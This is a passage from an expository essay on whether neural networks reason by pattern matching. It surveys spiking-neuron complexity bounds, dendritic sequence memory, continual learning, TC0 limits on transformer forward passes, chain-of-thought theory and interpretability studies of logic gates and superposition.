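The expansion grows quickly: with 100 inputs, the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products already make 5,150 terms. This is one reason to stack small modules in layers instead. In Wiskott and Sejnowski's simulations with one-dimensional objects, such a stack learned to ignore position, size, rotation or contrast, depending on what varied in its training data. It could handle new objects after training on only a few, but it did worse when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

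George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, group patterns that tend to follow one another. Their model of the neocortex, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, is a tree of identical nodes. Each node stores the patterns it receives and counts how often one follows another. It then uses these counts to divide the patterns into groups, so that transitions are common within a group and rare between groups. Each group becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next.

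Schapiro and colleagues' images would suit such a node well. Their graph has 30 links, and cutting three of them separates the communities. In the "temporal pooling" step, the node would output which community was active but not which image was on the screen. A node higher in the tree learns which groups in the nodes below occur together, so its states last longer and cover more of the scene.

A node also uses recent history to estimate which chain is active. At each moment, it passes its previous estimates through the transition probabilities and multiplies the results by the new evidence. An ambiguous pattern can therefore count as evidence for different chains, depending on what came before it.

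### Ordinary networks can learn from time too

The pooling node needs a memory of recent inputs whenever it runs, while slow feature analysis uses time only during training. The function that slow feature analysis learns takes input from a single moment, so a plain feedforward network could implement it, at least approximately. A network with no memory of past inputs can therefore contain concepts that a person or an algorithm learned from timing.

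Within neural network research, Wiskott (2003) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1989 and Peter Földiák in 1991. A modern version, contrastive learning, doesn't need labeled images. It adjusts an ordinary network so that two images from nearly the same moment get similar lists of numbers, while images from different moments get different ones.

*Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) used recordings of what 38 toddlers looked at to train networks with two methods that learn from closeness in time. Networks trained on video cropped around each point of gaze recognised objects better than networks trained with random gaze points or no eye movements. So toddlers' eye movements produce data that suit this kind of learning.

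Rolls (2021), in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, contrasts slow, unsupervised learning in the brain with deep networks that need thousands of labelled examples. The contrast is fair for networks trained on labels, but contrastive learning and language models don't need them. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and words that can precede the same continuations tend to end up with similar lists of numbers. Schapiro's team explained their own results in a similar way, proposing that a network learning to predict the next image develops similar internal patterns for images with the same successors.

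Temporal grouping is therefore a poor example of something brains can do and networks of weighted sums can't. Networks might still need more data than brains to learn it, but the experiments on monkeys and people don't measure that difference.

### What one spiking neuron can compute

A neuron's response to a spike fades within milliseconds, so two spikes can add up and push the neuron over its threshold only if they arrive close together. Some parts of the brain certainly use precise timing. For example, people can locate a sound from a difference of about ten microseconds between its arrival times at the two ears.

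In 1997, the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass turned this into a theorem about the number of units a network needs. One of his tasks is coincidence detection, where the input is n pairs of bits (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the answer is 1 if both bits in at least one pair are 1. A single spiking neuron can do this if a spike represents a 1 and the connection delays make the two spikes of a pair arrive together and different pairs arrive at different times. Only a complete pair can then make the neuron fire.

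Networks of threshold units need at least n/log₂(n + 1) units, or 101 for 1,000 pairs. Suppose that only one of the x bits, xᵢ, is 1, so the correct answer is yᵢ. Depending on the y bits, the correct answers for the n possible positions of that 1 can form any of 2ⁿ patterns. But for each unit, changing the y bits adds the same amount to its total wherever the 1 is, which is equivalent to moving its threshold. If the outputs of earlier units are fixed, moving a threshold past n totals can split them in at most n + 1 ways. A network of s units can therefore produce at most (n + 1)ˢ patterns, so (n + 1)ˢ must be at least 2ⁿ.

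The other task is element distinctness. The input is a list of n times, and the network has to output 1 if two are equal and 0 if all are at least one unit of time apart. Either answer is acceptable in all other cases. A spiking neuron receives n spikes at those times and fires if two coincide, while an ordinary network receives the times as n numbers.

For this task, a layered threshold network needs at least log₂(n!) units in its first layer, which is 8,530 for n = 1,000. There are n! ways to assign the times 1, 2, …, n to the inputs, and the correct answer for each is 0 because all the times differ. Any two of these assignments put some pair of inputs in opposite orders, so somewhere on the straight line between the assignments, that pair's times are equal and the correct answer is 1. If every first-layer unit gave the same output at both ends of the line, it would give that output along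 the whole line, and the network would still output 0 where the answer should be 1. Each assignment therefore needs its own combination of first-layer outputs, and since m units have only 2ᵐ combinations, 2ᵐ must be at least n!.

That argument fails for sigmoid units, which respond gradually. For them, Maass proved a lower bound of (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units, or 497 for n = 1,000. If we fix all the inputs but one, the fixed inputs only shift the units' biases. By choosing the fixed times, we can still require almost any set of yes and no answers for the remaining input. Eduardo Sontag proved that a network needs about one adjustable number for every two such answers. With the weights fixed, the only adjustable number in each hidden unit is its bias.

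### Is the difference a barrier?

The bounds are correct, but the networks they require are still a practical size. A thousand AND units and one OR unit can detect a coincidence in any of 1,000 pairs. For element distinctness, a ReLU network can sort the times and then compare neighbours, which takes roughly 80,000 units with a standard sorting design for 1,024 inputs. The number of units needed to match one spiking neuron grows with n, so it isn't strictly a constant factor, but the growth is limited because a cortical neuron has only on the order of 10,000 inputs.

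Much of the difference also comes from how the input arrives. Suppose we cut time into frames one unit long and show them to an ordinary threshold unit one after another. If its weights are 1 and its bias is −1.5, it outputs 1 whenever a frame contains two or more spikes. Equal times always share a frame, and times at least one unit apart never do, so this unit can solve element distinctness with a second unit that remembers whether the first has fired. Recurrent networks process input this way, and so do state-space models, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next and update it with each new input.

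Attention also makes coincidence detection easy. If the x bits form a query and the y bits form a key, their dot product counts the pairs in which both bits are 1. Using the single spiking neuron instead takes fewer units but more time. If each pair needs its own millisecond, the delays for 1,000 pairs must span a second, far longer than the delays along most connections in the brain.

It is unclear whether the cortex depends on such precision during reasoning. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron in the rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. Small disturbances would then spread and add considerable noise to the timing of later spikes. The team concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, the number of spikes a cell sends in a given period. The output of an artificial unit represents something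 close to a firing rate.

### Imitating a single neuron

London later worked with David Beniaguev and Idan Segev on the study people most often cite for the complexity of real neurons. In 2021, they simulated a large pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex in detail, with its branching dendrites and over a thousand synapses. They then trained artificial networks to predict when the simulated cell would fire, to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. One that worked well had seven layers of 128 units each, 896 in total, and took in about 150 milliseconds of past input.

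Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that let in more current when the voltage around them is already high. Several active synapses on the same branch can therefore produce a large, lasting local response. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Supporters of the efficiency objection can reasonably say that one neuron is not equivalent to one artificial unit. But 896 units per neuron is a constant factor, which comes to about 14 trillion units for the roughly 16 billion neurons of the human cortex. Beniaguev and colleagues also examined their networks' weights and described a dendritic branch as matching its input against templates in space and time. So the study raises the estimate of how much pattern matching a neuron does, but it doesn't suggest that the neuron does something other than pattern matching.

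The number of layers needed also depends on the network's components. The networks in the study had no memory, so they had to recompute the effect of each past input at every millisecond. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues built a model neuron with a set of slowly fading memories. It matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 trainable parameters, compared with millions in the earlier network.

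A brain may not use everything a neuron does. A network would also need many units to reproduce the exact voltages inside a transistor, but payroll software depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. To show that a neuron's extra complexity matters for reasoning, researchers would have to simplify the neurons in a working model and find that its reasoning got worse.

### Sequence memory in dendrites

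Jeff Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad proposed a function for this complexity in 2016. In their theory, each dendritic branch learns to recognise a small pattern of activity in other cells. When the branch detects its pattern, it raises the cell's voltage without making the cell fire, which puts the cell in a predictive state. If the expected input arrives, the cell fires slightly earlier than its neighbours and inhibits them.

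Suppose the network has learned the sequences A, B, C, D and X, B, C, Y. The letter B activates a group of columns, each with several cells that respond to it. When B follows A, only the cells that have learned to predict it in that context fire, and different cells in the same columns fire when it follows X. This difference carries over to C, so the network predicts D in the first case and Y in the second, although the last two letters were the same. If the network did not predict B, all the cells in B's columns fire, and the network predicts both D and Y after C.

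A branch needs very few synapses to recognise a pattern reliably. If 1% of cells are active at any moment and a branch responds only when ten particular cells are active, a random pattern will activate it about once in 10²⁰ times. A branch that responds when only most of its synapses are active is less exact but can tolerate noise. With dozens of branches, a single cell can recognise its place in dozens of different sequences.

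The theory doesn't give brains any computational ability that artificial networks lack. Recurrent networks can learn the same sequences, and a transformer can look back at the A or the X. In a comparison that Hawkins and Ahmad published with Yuwei Cui in the same year, their model was about as accurate as established methods, including the LSTM, a common recurrent network. But their model learned continuously from a stream of data, changing its synapses after each input with a simple local rule, while the LSTM had to stop for retraining.

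### Changing connections while working

Neurons in Li and DiCarlo's monkeys and in Tacikowski and colleagues' patients also changed as the subjects looked at pictures, without a separate training period. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Most of the neural changes in mice that learned a task for rewards also appeared in mice that only saw the same images. Mice that had already seen the images then learned the task faster. The paper describes earlier evidence for unsupervised learning from exposure alone as limited and indirect.

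A language model in normal use doesn't do this, because reading a prompt doesn't change its weights. This difference looks more important than spike timing, and it is the one Byrnes has come to emphasise.

Simply continuing to train a network doesn't work well, because networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier and can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a series of 2,000 tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of images apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Occasionally resetting a few little-used units largely prevented the decline.

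In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested something close to Byrnes's question about learning from one explanation. They asked a language model questions about short passages that it could no longer see. Training on the text of the passages barely helped, raising its accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. When the model first wrote notes on each passage's implications and then trained on those notes, it reached 39.7%. After the team also rewarded it for writing more useful notes, it reached 47.0%. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

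Other designs change some of their weights as they read. *Titans*, a paper by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a model that uses a small network as its memory and changes that network more when the text is surprising. In later work in 2025, they updated different parts of a network at different rates, so that some change with nearly every input and others keep older knowledge. They tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is still unclear whether the approach gives large models lasting knowledge.

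Using spikes alone doesn't provide this ability. *SpikingBrain*, a 2025 project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converted an existing language model with about 7 billion parameters to communicate with spikes, and also expanded the same model to 76 billion. The project aimed to save energy and handle long texts faster. Its spikes mainly encode the size of each activation, not precise times. By contrast, the much smaller network in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (2025) changes its synapses as it receives input. It learned a community structure like the one Schapiro's team used, and with no input it continued to produce sequences that followed the same links.

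All of these systems are still built from weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, sometimes with multiplication between activations. They differ in when the weights change and by what rule. If brains have the advantage there, the objection is about learning, and listing the operations that a trained network performs slowly won't capture it.

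## How many steps in a row a network can take

A trained network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can take in one forward pass. In the rule-chaining network, for example, each conclusion that depended on another new conclusion took two more layers.

Extra width can make up for missing depth, as in the two-layer lookup network for parity, but the width needed can grow exponentially with the input length n. The harder case is a network with a fixed number of layers whose width grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

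### What one pass can compute

The complexity class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate may have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a threshold unit with equal weights. TC0 therefore describes fairly well what a stack of simple pattern detectors can do with a fixed number of layers.

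TC0 circuits can compute parity, for example, because they can count the ones, much as the counting network did. They can also sort a list and multiply long numbers.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer's forward pass stays within TC0 as well. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and lists its assumptions: a fixed number of layers, a context length polynomial in n, and O(log n) bits of precision for the numbers inside the network. For a million tokens, log n is about 20.

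Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the usual proof. For each part of a transformer layer, they build a small circuit that does the same calculation, then connect the circuits. Attention is the hardest part because it averages up to n numbers. Majority gates can count, so they can add n short numbers in constant depth. Since each layer has constant depth and the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

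Attention makes routing much easier to learn, but by this coarse measure it doesn't let a network take more steps in a row than a stack of threshold units can.

The theorem depends on its assumption about precision. If precision stays constant as the input grows, the forward pass falls into AC0, a smaller class that has no majority gates and can't compute parity. A transformer with unlimited precision could do much more, but no real machine has unlimited precision. The theorem limits what a design with a fixed number of layers can do as inputs keep getting longer. Real models have a maximum context length, and for any single length, some large enough transformer can solve the problem.

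### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time:

| Places swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

The same three swaps in reverse order give C E B D A, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. The obvious method takes one step per swap. A quicker one combines neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combines neighbouring pairs of those, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. This puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

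David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five items is *complete* for NC1, which means that a simple translation turns every other NC1 problem into a problem about cups. His proof builds logic gates from two rearrangements, P and Q, each of which moves all five cups around a ring. The sequence is P, then Q, then P undone, then Q undone. If P and its undoing are missing, Q and its undoing cancel out, and vice versa. If both pairs are present, a suitable choice of P and Q leaves the cups in a new order, so the sequence acts as an AND gate.

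The combined effect again moves all five cups around in a single ring, so it can replace P or Q in a longer sequence. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit ten gates deep becomes a sequence of about a million rearrangements. With four cups, such sequences always cancel out by the third level, and tracking four cups is in TC0.

So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width could track five cups at every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Every claim in this area that a single pass can't do something beyond TC0 therefore rests on a conjecture.

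Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved the same for two other tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both with whole numbers modulo a prime. Another example is graph connectivity, the task of deciding from a list of links between points whether a path connects two of them. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a version with a start and two possible destinations, only one of which is connected to the start. They showed that if TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with a very small (logarithmic) amount of memory, a single pass can't solve this version at every size, and polynomially many passes that vote on the answer do hardly better than a coin toss.

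How much does this matter at ordinary lengths? Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and large models have more layers than that. He and colleagues measured how far small trained transformers actually get. They used the 60 rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce, with one rearrangement per token, and gave the correct running result at every position during training:

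| Layers | Rearrangements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

One layer can evidently handle several rearrangements, and twice as many layers can handle sequences nearly four times as long. The number of layers does limit how many reasoning steps a network can take in a row, but the limit is higher than one step per layer.

### How writing things down adds steps

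A chain of thought removes the fixed limit because the network can write out a result from its top layer as a word, then process that word starting from the bottom layer. Feng and colleagues say this increases the transformer's "effective depth". They constructed a five-layer transformer with five attention heads per layer that can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length by rewriting them one operation at a time.

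How much a chain adds depends on its length. For an input of length n, Kolaitis and Sengupta give these results:

| Tokens in the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | At most what a program can solve in about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

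(The second and third results assume a form of attention that gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and none to the others.)

In the proof for P, the transformer simulates a Turing machine. Each token it writes records one step of the machine, giving the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, finds the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then. It then looks up the next step in a small table, with entries such as "in state 3, reading a 1, write a 0 and move left".

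Unlike an unrolled circuit, this transformer uses the same weights at each step, so a million steps need no more units than ten steps do. However, the construction assumes that every step is correct. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects an error, completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

### How long the chain has to be

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum lengths for several tasks:

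| Task | The chain must grow at least like | A chain this long is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two of V points, given E one-way links | E log V | E log V |

The bound for multiplication holds even when the network only has to compute the middle digit of the product. The chain of steps that is long enough for multiplication uses a Fourier transform. For large numbers, it is much shorter than the schoolbook method, which takes about N² steps for N-digit numbers.

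In these proofs, each attention head looks at only one position. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a fraction of the input bits can "distract" all the heads, so that each number inside the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits for each written token then determines the whole chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free but no longer affect the answer. The network therefore can't compute parity with such a short chain, because changing any bit changes the parity.

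The bounds don't strictly apply to ordinary attention, which can average over all positions and so can, in principle, compute parity without any chain. The bounds also describe the worst case, so a typical input may need a shorter chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that the bounds are still relevant because many heads in real language models focus on a few positions. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary transformers can learn to use much shorter chains for these tasks.

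Several short chains are a poor substitute for one long chain, at least for finding paths. Mirtaheri and colleagues built graphs as rows of junctions. At each junction, a short path and a longer one lead to the next junction, and a third path is a dead end. They trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain, with the same total number of training tokens. On graphs with five junctions, the models produced a valid path this often:

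| Training chains | Valid paths |
|---|---|
| The shortest path | 0% |
| The path that a search found, without its dead ends | 11% |
| The whole search, including dead ends | 100% |

A single pass couldn't compute far enough ahead to identify the short branch, so the model trained on shortest paths chose more or less at random at each junction. Random choices at five junctions give the shortest path once in 768 attempts on average. A 90% chance of finding it at least once would require about 1,770 independent attempts, while the model trained on whole searches needed only one.

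In an experiment on graphs with three junctions, the team repeatedly retrained the second model on its own answers that contained a valid path. Its success rate rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. Its chains became longer and included backtracking from dead ends, which its original training data did not contain. Once chains are long enough for a fairly good success rate, though, extra attempts can be a better use of computing power than even longer chains.

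### Expressible but hard to learn

Parity is in TC0, and researchers have constructed transformers that compute it in one pass. Yet Amiri and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary training failed to find such a solution for long inputs. They explain this by *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. This number is 0 for almost every input to an AND of many bits, but it is N for every input to the parity of N bits.

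Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer which computes such a sensitive function must be at a very sharp minimum of the training error, where a small change to its weights ruins the answers. Training is therefore unlikely to settle there. If the model writes out a chain of running parities, each step depends on only two bits. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments with up to 500 bits, such chains worked even when the model wrote down only every third parity. Sparser chains failed, and writing a row of dots in place of the parities helped much less.

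Intermediate results can also help during training, even if the model never writes them down. He et al. trained four-layer transformers to add 128 numbers modulo 60 without a chain of thought. This is at least as hard as parity, because the answer is odd exactly when the number of odd inputs is odd. The models succeeded, probably because training supplied the correct running total at every position. Even with this help, training didn't always find a solution that exists. On another task in TC0, also with 60 possible answers, the models worked out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, guessed the rest, and reached 25% accuracy.

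One of the team's results probably reflects a limit on learning rather than on depth. When they trained models to write down only some of the running rearrangements of the cups, accuracy stayed at chance. They conclude that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain that records every second result does grow with the input. Depth can't explain the failure either, because each pass in that chain has to combine only two rearrangements, and four layers had been able to track about 30.

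### When a model can do without its chain

He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any TC0 circuit can reach on it. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as dots. The replacement and the final pass together form a TC0 circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. The same bound applies to any other method that runs the model a fixed number of times. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee success, because training may not find the right circuit.

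Again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling on accuracy for long random sequences of the 60 rearrangements is about 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is chance. Small transformers trained with a chain solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. After the team replaced the chain, accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%.

They also gave open-weight reasoning models the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. If each rotation carried the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall from 62% after four to 38% after eight, so accumulating errors could explain most of the decline. With filler in place of the chain of thought, no model scored above 3%.

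That last result is weak evidence for the theory. The models did just as badly without a chain on two tasks whose ceiling is 100%. And four rotations allow only about 13 million sequences, so a large enough network could store the answers. The models hadn't learned to do these tasks in one pass, but that doesn't show it's impossible.

On competition mathematics, replacing the chain lowered the models' accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered it by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. Sentence order matters little partly because a finished chain usually states the answer, which the model can copy even if the sentences are out of order. Given only the first half of its chains on one set of problems, Qwen3-32B answered 33% correctly, and 38% of the half-chains already contained the correct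 answer. So the chains help the models reach answers they didn't already have. But nobody knows how many competition problems a network could solve in one pass, and a different model might solve more than these did.

### Learning to continue beyond the training length

A chain that works for 20 swaps is more useful if the same model can also handle 200. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to track states through ordinary gradient-based training if its examples include the intermediate states. The proof covers tasks complete for NC1, so if the usual conjecture holds, the model learned to do something that no single pass could do.

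How far the skill extends depends on whether the start and end positions determine which move was made. On a dial with six positions, only one turn moves the pointer from position 2 to position 5. After training on short problems of this kind, the transformer can handle far longer ones. With a ball under one of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements of the cups move the ball from place 2 to place 5. On problems of this kind, the transformer can handle only a fixed multiple of the training length.

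Huang and colleagues trace this to attention, which the model uses to find the next move in the list at each step. For the dial, the model learns to put almost all of its attention on the right entry. For the cups, the other moves draw some attention away from the right one, and they draw more as the list gets longer.

One remedy is to train the model on its own written-out solutions to problems twice as long as those it was trained on. This works because the model can solve somewhat longer problems than those in its training. Repeating the process ten times multiplies the length by about 1,000. The proof is for a small, simplified transformer and an artificial task, but experiments on similar tasks gave the predicted results.

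### Byrnes's argument about written notes

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes argued that the number of layers limits how long a transformer can deliberate. He wrote that if it imitates the first 100 milliseconds of a search in the neocortex, it can never go further, whereas a person can keep thinking.

A commenter objected that GPT-3 could answer some questions correctly only after talking them through. Byrnes partly conceded the point, but doubted that written notes would help a model develop an idea, turn it into a single unit and then build on it, because each new pass has to understand the notes from scratch. He imagined that this might take 30 of GPT-3's 96 layers, which might not leave enough to build the next idea, let alone a tall hierarchy of ideas. He thought a model would have to store new ideas in its weights to get more than one or two steps beyond the concepts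 in its training data.

Another participant asked why the remaining 66 layers wouldn't be enough, and whether brains also have to do something similar with working memory. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps. But he thought inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many dependent on others, and that people have to absorb such insights into permanent memory before they can build on them. He added that if the transformer had some form of recurrence, "maybe all bets are off".

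A chain of thought is a form of recurrence. If a pass uses 30 layers to read a note and 66 to improve it, it can write down the improved note, and the next pass has all 96 layers again. Rereading slows the model down, but it doesn't take more layers with each pass as long as each note makes sense by itself. The current order of the cups is such a note, because the model can continue from it without knowing the earlier swaps. The steps of the Turing machine work in a similar way, which is why a fixed number of layers is enough for every problem in P.

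Byrnes's worry does apply to notes that don't make sense by themselves. Suppose a reader can understand each new idea only after understanding the one before. Within a pass, information moves up one layer at a time, so if the first idea takes 30 layers to understand and each further idea takes five more, a 96-layer network has room for only 13 further ideas. Good notes can avoid this, just as a mathematician can use a theorem without going through its proof again because the statement contains what the next step needs. So the argument shows at most that a transformer will struggle with ideas that nobody can state compactly, and gives no reason to expect a limit of one or two steps.

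Reasoning models, which came later, work through long chains of steps that build on earlier results, and they do much worse at mathematics without these chains. That is hard to reconcile with the view that notes can't support extended deliberation. It is weaker evidence that notes can support reasoning with *new* concepts, since cups, graphs and competition problems mostly involve familiar ones. A model also loses any new idea it works out in its chain when the conversation ends, unless someone keeps the text or trains the model on it. Byrnes's claim that some insights have to go into the weights is more plausible for lasting knowledge than for how many steps a model can take.

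### Is a repeated pattern match still pattern matching?

Each pass of a transformer is roughly a shallow stack of pattern detectors. A transformer that repeatedly writes a token and reads it back can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, much as a person multiplies on paper by writing down intermediate results and using them in later steps. Someone who thinks reasoning consists of patterned responses to cues can fairly cite this as support.

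But the repetition and the written record, which a single pass lacks, are not pattern detectors, and they account for much of the result. As with the payroll software, an explanation has to cover the order of the steps and what the system stores between them, as well as the individual operations.

"Reasoning by pattern matching" is accurate if it means that every step is a pattern match, but misleading if it means that the final answer comes from a resemblance to stored answers. A sequence of 1,000 random cup swaps will almost certainly be new to any model, and its answer depends on every swap. A model that tracks the cups correctly has to apply a rule to each swap in turn, even if it recognises each case of the rule as a familiar pattern.

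Huang and colleagues' results show why it can be difficult to tell from a model's outputs whether it has learned a rule or only memorised examples. When their transformer fails on a long list of rearrangements, it looks like a model that only memorised short lists. According to their analysis, it has learned what each rearrangement does, but its attention spreads over the wrong entries and it loses track of its position in the list.

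## What trained networks have been found to compute

Transformers can express many reasoning procedures, but training doesn't always find them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018.

### A correct solution that training missed

BERT's task was like the earlier example with the propositions p, q, r, s and t, except that the rules were written as text. For example, given that Alice is smart and that anyone smart is evil, BERT had to determine whether Alice is evil. Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and required at most six inference steps.

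Zhang and colleagues began by choosing BERT's weights by hand so that the first layer organises the text and each later layer carries out one round of inference. This version solved every problem that needed ten or fewer steps.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on hundreds of thousands of random problems, which they generated by two methods. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The answers-first method picks which statements will be true and then adds random rules that agree with them. The trained models scored as follows:

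| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Both methods can generate every possible problem, and both use the same rules of logic, so a model that had learned to chain rules would have done well in all four rows. A model trained on both sets did well on both, but it got only 55% of the six-step problems right on a slightly altered version of the answers-first set.

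The models were relying on statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a problem. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer to a problem with many rules is usually "true". In the rules-first set, "true" was correct for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues removed this correlation from the test problems, the rules-first model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. When they removed it from the training problems, the new model got 68% of the six-step answers-first problems right, compared with 57% for the original.

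Removing every clue is impractical because clues combine. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 91% have the answer "true". Of those that also have 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% do. To balance true and false answers in this group alone, the team would have needed to generate about 56 times as many problems as they kept.

The number of rules accounts for only seven percentage points of the rules-first model's accuracy, so the model must have used something else too. It may have learned a few rounds of real inference and guessed on problems that needed more, since it solved two-step problems of both kinds almost perfectly. That can't explain the results of the answers-first model, which did worse on two-step rules-first problems than on six-step ones. BERT also had to answer in one pass, and its training didn't include the intermediate results that help networks learn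 tasks such as parity.

### Logic gates in trained networks

Researchers usually have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned. *Zoom In* describes how InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, recognises dogs' heads. The network has one path for heads that face left and another for heads that face right, and each path inhibits the other. A later unit responds to heads facing either way, which makes it roughly an OR gate. The researchers were surprised that training had produced this solution, because the network could have just detected eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the picture.

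Researchers tested their understanding of curve-detecting units by setting the weights by hand, and the new units behaved much like the originals. But many units have no single meaning. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also forms a clear car detector and then, in the next layer, spreads the car information over units that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it lets the network use fewer units as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It also makes circuits hard to read, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections between meanings.

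*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* found readable logic despite such mixing. One small network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, was trained to output 1 if both inputs in any of eight pairs were 1. Training gave each pair a code of several units rather than a single unit of its own. The code for inputs 3 and 11 consisted of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, each of which worked as a rough AND gate for the two inputs. Unit 4 also belonged to the codes of three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs, whose codes shared only units 0 and 4. When both inputs were 1, the shared units produced a false signal, which another unit with a negative output weight helped to cancel.

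The researchers could recover the formula from the first layer's weights by matching each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in size. With enough training data, this nearly always identified every pair, although there are about two million ways to divide 16 inputs into pairs. But they knew in advance that the formula consisted of pairs, and nobody has that kind of information about a language model.

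In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The network had 1,000 hidden units for 4,950 pairs, and no single unit corresponded to any particular AND. Each unit had a weight for every input, and nearly all of a unit's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. The two values seemed to be assigned to inputs at random.

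For any two inputs, there are therefore four kinds of unit. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they respond like this:

| Unit's weights for the two inputs | Neither input active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
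| Both −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer gets the combined output by adding the rows for "both 0.1" and "both −0.25", subtracting the two rows with mixed weights, and multiplying the result by 4. A third active input adds noise, which the layer reduces by averaging over many units of each kind. A researcher who searched this network for a separate AND detector for each pair would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute ANDs.

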